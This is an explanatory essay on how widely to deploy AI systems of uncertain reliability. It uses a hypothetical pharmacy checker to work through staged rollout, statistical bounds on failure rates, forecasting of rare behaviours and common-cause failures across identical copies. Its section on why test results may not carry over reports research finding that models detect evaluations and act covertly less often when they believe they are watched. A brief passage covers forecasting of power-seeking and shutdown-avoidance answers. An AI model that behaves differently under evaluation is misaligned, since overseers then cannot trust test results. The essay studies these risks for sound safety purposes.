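# How widely to deploy AI systems whose reliability is uncertain

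## The decision and the terms it needs

An organisation with a capable AI system has to decide how widely to use it. It can switch the system on everywhere at once, try it in a few places, hold part of it back, or use it without telling anyone. The decision is hard when nobody knows how often or how badly the system will fail, because wide use multiplies the failures along with the benefits. AI developers face this decision before each release, and so do the hospitals, banks and armies that buy their products.

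A hypothetical pharmacy chain has 10,000 shops that each check 100 prescriptions a day, or one million in total. It has bought an AI checker that compares each prescription with the patient's record and flags anything that looks wrong. The checker did well in tests, and the managers must now decide how many shops get it.

Real companies are in a similar position. CVS Health (2026) announced that it uses language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, to interpret doctors' directions on prescriptions across about 9,000 pharmacies. The company says pharmacists keep the final authority. It claims measurable results but gives no error rate in the announcement.

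People make mistakes at this work too. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, an experiment with pill-recognition software, cites error rates that can exceed 1 per cent when pharmacists verify that the medicine in the bottle matches the label. At 1 per cent, the invented chain would make 10,000 such errors a day without AI. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes language models as less expert than pharmacists, but cites a trial by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a physician together caught significantly more medication errors than either did alone. The chain therefore has good reason both to want the checker in its shops and to doubt it.

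### The four dimensions of breadth

The number of shops is only a rough measure of how widely the chain uses its checker. Breadth of deployment has four dimensions: the number of copies running at once, the number of users, the tasks and the permissions. The chain can expand any one of these without changing the others. A shop may run one copy on a quiet morning and five in the evening rush, for the same customers and the same checks. If a central computer with spare capacity takes on another town's prescriptions, the chain adds users but no copies. It adds a task when the checker also starts answering calls about refills. It expands permissions when the checker, which used to advise the pharmacist, is allowed to release the bottle itself.

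Changes in permissions are easy to overlook because almost nothing visible changes in the shop. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes three kinds of human control that also apply well to the pharmacy. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval, so the checker gives an opinion and the pharmacist decides on every bottle. In supervised operation, the machine carries on unless someone intervenes, so the checker would release bottles while a pharmacist watched a screen. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can intervene in time, and the chain would hear of a mistake from a patient or a hospital.

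As the time between a failure and its correction changes along this scale, so does what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person stops it. The aggregate damage potential is that harm added up over all copies in use. Scharre warns that approval protects patients only if the pharmacist has enough information to judge, and that supervision protects them very little if the machine works faster than the supervisor can react.

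Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, defines six levels of user access. From most closed to most open, they are fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can use; staged release; access on the developer's servers; access through a programming interface; downloadable models; and fully open systems, whose every component anyone can download. Some of these steps are hard to reverse, because a developer can cut off users of a model it hosts but has little control over copies on other people's machines.

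### Five choices that combine

Massed deployment means using all or most of the available capacity at the same time, as when the checker goes live in 10,000 shops on one Monday. A reserve is capacity that the chain deliberately holds back to use later or to replace what fails. For example, the chain could install the checker in 2,000 shops and leave it switched off. Shops that the technicians haven't reached yet are a backlog and don't count as a reserve.

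Concealment means keeping a capability, or its use, secret from rivals or the public. A chain may announce that it owns a checker without saying where the checker runs. Solaiman notes that, at the extreme, only a select group inside the developer knows that a system exists.

Dispersal means spreading work over separate sites or over systems that differ from one another. Separate sites help against a fire or a power cut, but not against a software error if every site runs the same program. In that case, the chain needs a second, different checker.

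A staged rollout widens use in steps, and each step depends on the results of the previous one. A chain that adds 1,000 shops a month on a fixed timetable, whatever happens in the first 1,000, does not meet this definition. Solaiman uses the term more loosely, for any release in steps over a predetermined time. Her example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied the risks with outside partners.

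The chain can combine these choices. It could buy checkers from two makers, install each maker's checkers in 500 shops, keep another 1,000 installations ready, tell its competitors nothing, and decide on the remaining shops after seeing the first results.

For AI developers, the most important combination is a model that is kept secret from the public but used heavily inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes models that go to the developer's staff before the public, and others that are never released outside the company. The restricted releases of 2026, which gave selected customers a model before the public, lie somewhere between secrecy and general release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats public access as unimportant for most concerns about a model in internal use. It focuses on "privileged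 tasks", which shape the developer's own research and operations, such as training new models, evaluating them, or maintaining the company's infrastructure.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and 20 per cent expected public release. The sample is small, and some participants also pointed to factors that work against keeping models internal, including commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that internal systems run with fewer safety constraints than public ones, but describes this as speculation because outsiders cannot inspect them. A company that says it is holding a model back may still have deployed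 it internally, with thousands of copies running on its most sensitive work.

### Uncertain rates and shared faults

Suppose the managers know the checker's failure rate, which is the share of uses that end in a failure of a stated kind. If it wrongly passes one prescription in 10,000, for example, the chain can expect 100 such errors a day, and if the errors are independent, the count will lie between 80 and 120 on most days. A single shop will average one about every 100 days. The managers may find that rate intolerable or a great improvement on what they have. But if the checker is worth having in one shop at that rate, it is worth having in all of them, so long as costs and benefits add up from shop to shop. The managers would learn nothing new about the rate from a small trial.

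Now suppose that they do not know the rate. The tests leave a nine-in-ten chance that the checker errs once in 100,000 prescriptions, and a one-in-ten chance that it errs 91 times in 100,000. The average of the two cases, weighted by their chances, is again one in 10,000:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10 errors per 100,000 prescriptions.

But with the checker in every shop, the chain will have either about 10 errors a day or about 910, not 100, and that will continue until someone changes something.

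The number of shops matters a great deal here. A hundred shops check 70,000 prescriptions in a week, which should produce one error or none if the checker is good and about 64 if it is bad. That difference is large enough to tell the two cases apart. If the chain had equipped every shop, a bad checker would have produced about 6,400 errors in the same week. The small trial works only if somebody checks the prescriptions a second time, because the managers can't learn from errors that nobody catches. If the checker is good, which is the likelier case, the trial leaves 9,900 shops without it for a week.

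Having many shops would average out the doubt if each shop had a checker of its own design, with its own one-in-ten chance of being bad. About 1,000 shops would then have a bad checker, and the chain would almost certainly make close to 100 errors a day. Identical copies, however, are either all good or all bad. Adding shops doesn't change the chance that the checker is bad, but it increases the number of errors if it is.

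Because all copies of a system are identical, a type-wide fault is present in every one. A damaged file on one shop's computer affects only that copy, so it harms only that shop's patients and stands out when someone compares the shop with its neighbours. Patients take some medicines once a week, and taking them daily can kill. Suppose the checker misreads one way of writing "weekly", which appears in one prescription in 10,000. If only one shop has the fault, it mishandles one such prescription about every 100 days. If every shop has it, the chain mishandles about 100 on the first day, and no shop looks worse than any other.

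Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighter jets suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do on crossing it. Scharre argues that a flaw in one such system is likely to exist in all identical ones. If the eight jets had used different navigation systems, fewer of them would probably have failed.

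AI makes this sameness common beyond any single fleet or chain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that only well-resourced companies can afford to build the leading models. Many products are therefore likely to rely on a few similar models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a fault in a model can spread to every application that depends on it, and even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

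A second opinion loses much of its value for the patient when it comes from the same model as the first. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the general point that trying another place protects people far less when the two places' errors are correlated. As an illustration, suppose two checkers each miss one dangerous prescription in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million, but if they are copies that always err together, both miss it once in 1,000 and the second check adds no protection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal version of this argument, in which institutions that share a model make perfectly correlated errors. That is the extreme case, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two copies can therefore answer the same question differently, and a second check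 may catch some of what the first missed.

News reports seldom contain enough evidence to tell a shared fault from a run of bad luck. For *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency*, Alfred (2026) spoke to nearly a dozen customers of Kinney Drugs, a chain in Vermont and New York that had introduced an AI assistant for refills. Customers of different shops described similar problems, including delays and requests for the wrong refills, and one had four bottles of something she takes twice a week. A shared fault would produce complaints like these, but so few accounts can't establish that there was one. The assistant also telephones patients, which is a different job from a checker's.

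### What armies and engineers contribute

Armies have long considered how much of a force to commit when the situation is unclear. The U.S. Army's field manual *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) sets out nine principles of war. (The Army issued a newer edition in March 2025, as Maxwell (2025) noted in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*.) Mass means concentrating combat power at a decisive point. Economy of force, its counterpart, means deliberately accepting risk in some areas to be superior in others, because a commander seldom has enough force to be strong everywhere. Surprise, which the Army calls a "powerful, but temporary, combat multiplier", depends partly on concealing capabilities. Commanders also keep reserves as a hedge, and they have more reason to hold forces back when they know less about the enemy's intentions.

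The military vocabulary is useful, but the reasons behind it often do not apply to a pharmacy chain. Troops should concentrate only for as long as necessary because they are easier for an enemy to attack when bunched together. No enemy times a misread dosage for the moment when the chain is most exposed. Hackers and forgers might time their attacks that way, so the military comparison holds up better for them. A commander may also weaken one sector, and accept losses there, to win in another, but a pharmacy chain cannot plan to harm patients in one town for the sake of patients in the next.

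A general's reserves are troops that he could use elsewhere and cannot quickly replace. Copies of a checker are rarely scarce in this way, because another one costs little beyond the computing power to run it. The chain holds copies back mainly to limit what a hidden fault can affect. If a copy fails because of such a fault, a fresh copy can't relieve it as a fresh battalion relieves a beaten one, because the fresh copy has the same fault.

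Safety engineering is closer to the pharmacy's situation, because engineers usually face no enemy and have no licence to accept losses. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It describes a cycle in which engineers look for sources of risk, choose measures against them, judge what risk remains, and continue after the product has reached the market. The process assumes that people make mistakes, so no step can deliver absolute certainty. The chain would therefore treat the decision to switch the checker on as one step among several, and someone would keep looking for faults afterwards.

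This comparison also has limits. A worn bearing fails in one machine while the others keep running, and an engineer who expects the same of software will underestimate how many copies can fail at once. Engineers also have less guidance on how much risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that for a long-established product, engineers may be able to look up the threshold in a technical standard. They expect no such shortcut for new general-purpose AI, and they regard the judgement as partly moral, one that the engineering team and its managers should not make alone. The chain therefore has to decide what failure rate it could accept as well as estimate the actual rate, and it has only the tests to base that estimate on before the first shop switches the system on.

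## Working out what the tests have shown

Suppose the chain has run the checker on 3,000 old prescriptions whose right answers its pharmacists already know, and the checker wrongly passed none of them. The managers can conclude at most that the checker rarely makes this mistake, not that it never does. Simple arithmetic shows how often it still might.

### What a clean test rules out

Call the unknown failure rate p. The chance that one check goes well is 1 − p, and if the checks are independent, the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a long clean run takes remarkable luck. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck at odds of one in twenty, so the largest failure rate that they would still take seriously is the one for which

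(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the left into n × ln(1 − p), which is very close to −np when p is small, and the right into −2.996. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. For the chain's 3,000 clean checks, the bound is 0.1 per cent. At a million checks a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

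The checker may well be far better than that. But a checker that made 1,000 errors a day would still get through the test one time in twenty, and one that made 500 would get through more than one time in five. Lower bounds need proportionally more checks:

| Clean checks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day in 10,000 shops | Time 100 shops need for the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
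| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | under a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 30 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 300 days |

One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the checker had failed once in its 3,000 checks, the managers would have to allow for nearly 1,600 failures a day.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answers. If pharmacists wrote the answer key for 3,000 prescriptions and erred at the 1 per cent rate mentioned earlier, the key would contain about 30 mistakes. Each could hide a failure or make a correct answer look like one. AI researchers have the same problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a customer-service test with 50 airline tasks, but dropped 24 of them because other researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in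 them.

The rule also treats all failures as equally serious. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) as benign and a few as catastrophic. Overlooking a duplicate vitamin counts as one failure, and so does letting through a daily dose of a weekly medicine. The managers therefore need to decide which kind of failure to count before they start, because they can learn little about the deadly failures from a bound on all failures together.

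### The chance that further use will be clean

The managers may care less about p than about what will happen next week. To forecast that from a test with no failures, they need Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, which describes their beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and update it using the results.

The simplest prior is uniform and treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean checks, the belief in each rate p shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, because high rates would seldom have produced a clean run. Scaled so that the total is 1, the new belief is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that m further uses are all clean is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over that belief:

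∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 3,000 checks without a failure, the checker has a 97 per cent chance of a day without failures in one shop, but a 0.3 per cent chance of a first day without failures across the whole chain. Its chance of completing another 3,000 checks without a failure is almost exactly one half, and the chance of doubling a clean record is about the same however long the record is.

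*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same even odds for running time. If an observer had no earlier opinion about a program's reliability, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

Such observers are rare. The uniform prior gives half its weight to checkers that fail more often than they succeed, and no company would test one of those. An observer who starts from that prior still expects about 333 failures a day after 3,000 clean checks. Suppose instead that the managers have either the good or the bad checker from the previous section, with 10 and 910 errors a day, and that before the 3,000 checks they put the odds at nine to one on the good one. The good checker would complete the checks without an error 97 per cent of the time, and the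 bad one 6.5 per cent of the time. After 3,000 clean checks, the chance that they have the bad one drops from 10 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, and they should expect 17 failures a day, about a twentieth of the forecast that the uniform prior gives from the same evidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits the harm that a badly chosen prior can do. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents this as a way to keep the rigour of Bayesian methods while reducing the risk that people misuse them without noticing.

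Suppose that, before testing, the managers can defend only the claim that they are 90 per cent confident the checker errs at most once in 100,000 prescriptions. They want to be 95 per cent confident that it errs no more than once in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly one in 100,000 and the remaining 10 per cent just above one in 10,000, where a bad checker is hardest to detect. Even with this prior, about 8,300 error-free checks are enough, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the managers could defend only 50 per cent confidence before testing, they would need about 33,000, so using their prior would not reduce the amount of testing.

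The argument then depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. A good record in another pharmacy chain would help support it. A maker's reputation is weaker evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we had no earlier opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only five in six after four successes. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so even this figure may be too high for the new product.

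The assumption that the tests are independent also needs justifying. If the 3,000 test prescriptions are really 300 different ones with ten near-copies of each, the chain may have learned little more than it would have from 300 tests, and the bound could be closer to 1 per cent than to 0.1 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative inference to this problem by treating the chance of a failure right after another failure as a separate unknown. The next section covers correlation between the running copies, which is a different problem.

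### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. Aviation authorities wanted systems in civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this figure reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But an observer with no prior beliefs would have to watch software run for a billion hours without failing before giving even odds that it would run for another billion. Strong prior beliefs shorten the wait only by assuming the result. In another of their examples, a thousand hours of testing justifies even odds of a million failure-free hours only if the observer more or less believed in the million beforehand.

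In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets for expensive aerospace systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

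Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long tests. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and extrapolated the trend in failure rate as bugs were fixed. They estimated that bringing one program to the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. The common faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that ruling this out requires another long run without failures.

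The problem became more widely known with driverless cars. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death, by the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

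That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths during the test. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than people and the testers wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock found common failures much easier to measure. Reported crashes happen 190 times per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough, and the fleet could drive that far in a month. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish the cars' death rate before they go on sale, and they recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

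One reply is that nobody starts testing in complete ignorance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies conservative inference to the same problem, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that this method could reduce the test mileage to a feasible level for a developer who is already fairly confident in the car. A developer without that confidence still has to drive the full distance, while an overconfident one will stop testing too early.

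Others object to the pessimism about software in general. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini, the two earlier critics, returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They complained that people kept quoting them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that they had never set. They wrote that the level of reliability testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence somebody is willing to pay for. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, and the doubt had moved to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the judge of right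 and wrong answers was reliable.

The pharmacy checker falls under an exception that Butler and Finelli allowed. A system is easier to assess if it receives few inputs and testers can supply them much faster than they arrive in real use. In their example, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can hardly supply them any faster. But a shop sends the checker only 100 prescriptions a day, and a data centre could work through years of old ones in an afternoon. The chain's testing is limited by the number of pharmacists available to establish the right answers.

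The chain can therefore show that the checker meets a limit of one error in 10,000, but it probably can't do the same for a limit on fatal errors. To show that the checker causes fewer than one death in 100 million prescriptions, the managers would need 300 million checks without a fatal error. That would take all 10,000 shops 300 days, so the managers would have to deploy the checker everywhere before they knew whether they should.

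Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that engineers should design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such a figure. British nuclear guidelines at the time capped the reliability that could be claimed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands, whatever its tests had shown. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

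The rule of three treats every check that finds no failure alike. A tester can learn more than this from a language model, because its answers are partly random and the tester can ask the same question many times. Two questions may both get a good answer on the first try, even though one would get a bad answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this difference. For each question in a test set, they measured the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling repeatedly or by using the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then kept only the ten questions with the highest chance. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods and heatwaves, suggests that the worst case should get worse along a predictable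 curve as the sample grows. On a suitable scale this curve is a straight line, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to larger samples.

For example, suppose the riskiest prescription in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of a wrong answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, or to three quarters of its previous value. The method assumes that it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prescriptions, to 2.25, then 1.69, then 1.27. The riskiest prescription in a million would then have about a 5 per cent chance of a wrong answer, even though the test on 1,000 prescriptions probably produced no failures.

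Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 per cent did. Forecasts that are too low give false comfort. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the questions. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is very dangerous, because many small chances add up.

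In a second set of trials, the researchers gave a model 100,000 background instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

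A factor of ten is a wide margin for a pharmacy, because it is the difference between 10 failures a day and 100. The experiments also extrapolated no more than a thousandfold, from 100 questions to 100,000, although the researchers expect the line to continue. The line is fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky test set can tilt it. The method also needs early signs of failure. The checker imagined in the previous section always misreads one way of writing "weekly", which appears in one prescription in 10,000. A test with 3,000 prescriptions has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such prescription. The ten riskiest prescriptions in the test would then give no hint of the fault, because a checker that always gets this kind wrong and every other prescription right shows no gradual rise in risk to extrapolate.

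### Why good results may not carry over

Everything so far assumes that the checker meets the same kinds of prescription in use as in the test. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a program's reliability depends on its setting, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one setting to another. Jones and colleagues studied only increases in the number of questions, not changes in their nature.

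If the chain tested its checker only on prescriptions from city hospitals, it might have left out a style of handwriting or abbreviation that makes up 1 per cent of the national total. A checker that failed on one in twenty of those would make 500 errors a day, yet it could process any number of city prescriptions without a mistake. Language models can also make mistakes because of changes that a person would barely notice. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions for each test task in five ways without changing the meaning, and many models did worse on the new wording. The same models coped well when the researchers deliberately broke some of the models' tools.

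Updates raise a similar difficulty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts test evidence only for the version of the software that was tested. If the checker runs on a model that another company hosts and updates every few months, the 3,000 clean checks may come from a version that is no longer in use. Still, discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when the new version differs only slightly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent extensions of conservative inference that let an assessor carry over some of that evidence if she can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for software as opaque as a language model. The chain can at least insist on a fixed version and repeat its tests before accepting another.

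A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI jointly reported in September 2025 that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be evaluating them, and that they acted covertly less often when they believed this. A model that behaves this way has a different failure rate in tests than in use, so even three million clean checks would give a good estimate only of its failure rate in tests.

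The danger is greatest for misbehaviour that a model has some reason to hide, and it has no obvious reason to hide a misread dosage. Still, the checker may treat a tidy set of invented patients more carefully than real prescriptions during the evening rush. The chain can guard against this by running the checker silently on live prescriptions, while pharmacists decide every case as before, and comparing the answers afterwards. This also removes most of the difference between test inputs and real ones, at least for the shops that take part.

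### How much success the job requires

Whether a result is good enough depends on the success rate the job requires, and small differences in that rate matter more than they seem to. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR reports one horizon for 50 per cent success and a shorter one for 80 per cent.

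The horizon can shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, and it completes ten-hour tasks half the time, its horizon at 80 per cent success is a little over three hours. At 99 per cent it is about nine minutes, and at 99.9 per cent it is less than one minute. Real agents need not follow this pattern, but a manager who reads about a ten-hour horizon should know that the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

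Higher average success doesn't guarantee steadier behaviour either. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant work and customer service, running each task five times. They scored consistency from 0, for a task an agent solves half the time, to 1, for a task it always solves or always fails. An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which hardly improved on the assistant tasks and improved moderately in customer service.

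Newer models broke rules less often and stated their confidence more accurately on average. But they did not consistently get better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, and a pharmacist needs that information to know which prescriptions to check again. The study used two sets of tasks, one of 165 and one of 26, with one software set-up for each, and a language model judged whether rules had been broken. The study is good evidence that reliability needs its own measurements, but weak evidence about how reliable a system would be in any particular pharmacy.

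Rabanser and colleagues recommend asking for more reliability as an agent gains autonomy. They note that programmers adopted AI coding assistants widely despite their faults because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. Human review also affects how many of the pharmacy checker's failures, at most 1,000 a day, reach patients. All of them do if the checker releases the bottles itself, but no more than about 100 a day do if pharmacists still approve every bottle and catch nine mistakes in ten.

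## Working out what happens when every copy fails together

The pharmacy managers now have an upper limit on the average number of failures a day. An average is enough for planning when failures arrive at a steady pace, but a chain where ten checkers fail every day can have the same average as one where none fail for years and then all 10,000 fail on the same morning. To tell which kind of chain they run, the managers need to know how likely the copies are to fail together and how much total damage they could do before anyone stops them.

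### From one failing system to all of them

The term damage potential comes from Scharre's study of autonomous weapons. He builds it up in steps, starting with inherent hazard, which is the harm a system can do if it performs its task wrongly. This hazard depends on the task and the surroundings. A driverless car is more hazardous than a toaster, and more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track.

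Scharre then adds the time between the start of a failure and its correction. The system keeps running while somebody notices the failure, works out what is wrong and acts. He thinks a steering wheel in a driverless car gives only the illusion of control in dense traffic at high speed, because an inattentive passenger can't take over in time. The same wheel could save lives in a slow car with an attentive driver.

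The damage potential of one system depends on hazard and time and, for a weapon, also on how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Scharre's last step is to add up the damage potential of all systems of the same type operating at once, since they probably share any flaw.

His main example compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical. He supposes that all four use the same sensor and targeting software, and that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

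The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to aim it at a known or likely radar. A faulty HARM can hit a wrong object only if that object is in its narrow field of view during the flight, and the crew can then stop firing more of them. The Harpy is a flying bomb that circles for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar when it finds one. Each Harpy also destroys only one target, but it has far more time and space to find a wrong one, and its operators may be unable to recall those already in the air.

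The hypothetical weapons are drones that carry several missiles and return to base. If a person has to approve each target, the drone can search as widely as a Harpy, but its controller can refuse further strikes after the first mistake. If no approval is needed, the drone might stay up for 8 to 24 hours, roam thousands of miles and keep hitting wrong targets until it runs out of missiles. For example, 20 faulty Harpies in the air could destroy up to 20 wrong targets, while 20 faulty drones with six missiles each could destroy 120.

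The same calculation applies to the pharmacy chain. Suppose each of its 10,000 shops fills ten prescriptions an hour, the checkers release bottles themselves, and a bad update makes them approve everything. If nobody notices for three hours, each shop hands out 30 unchecked bottles and the chain hands out 300,000. If pharmacists approve every bottle and stop at the first bad one, each shop releases at most one bad bottle, but the chain could still release 10,000. A safeguard that works well in each shop can still leave a large number of bad bottles across the chain.

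These totals are upper limits. Scharre argues that a fleet-wide failure could be catastrophic even if each autonomous weapon fails less often than one under human control. He may well be right, but the upper limit is the same whether such a failure happens once a year or once in a million years. Managers who looked only at the upper limit would never install the checker, so they also need some idea of how often the copies will fail together.

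### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because their plants rely on backups. If a pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, adding an equally reliable backup that fails independently reduces the chance of both failing to one in a million. This calculation doesn't hold for common-cause failures, in which several parts fail at once for the same reason. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the power supply and the tsunami that followed topped the flood walls. Scharre notes that the water knocked out 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

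The beta-factor model is the simplest of the methods that engineers now use. It splits a part's failure probability, q, in two. A share β of it comes from causes that disable every part in the group at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one part:

q = βq + (1 − β)q.

If β is one tenth, both pumps fail about once in 10,000 times instead of once in a million. A third identical pump hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too.

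Suppose each of the pharmacy chain's 10,000 shops runs one copy of the checker, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day and staying down until the next. The chain then averages ten breakdowns a day. If the breakdowns are independent, there will be between 4 and 16 on most days.

Now suppose that a tenth of the probability is shared. Each copy has a 9 in 10,000 chance of breaking down on its own, which gives nine breakdowns on an ordinary day. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that all 10,000 copies break down together, which adds one to the average:

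10,000 × 9/10,000 + 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 9 + 1 = 10.

The average is the same as before, but the chain will lose every checker on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. It has roughly a one-in-six chance of such a day in its first five years. Other values of β leave the average at ten as well:

| Shared part of the failure probability (β) | Breakdowns on an ordinary day | Average wait for a day when every copy fails |
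|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | never happens |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 274 years |
| 0.1 | 9 | 27 years |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 years |

As β rises, fewer failures occur on ordinary days. If all of a chain's failures were shared, it would have a perfect record until the day every copy failed together, and its managers might take that record as proof of quality.

Having more shops doesn't help the managers find out which row they are in. The previous section's tests went faster with more copies because each copy added checks, but each day is only one trial for a shared failure, whether the chain has ten shops or 10,000. By the rule of three, the managers would need 30,000 days without a total breakdown, or 82 years, to be 95 per cent confident that such breakdowns happen on no more than one day in 10,000. So they have to estimate β mainly by looking for things the copies share, such as an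 update that reaches every shop on the same night or a single company that hosts the model.

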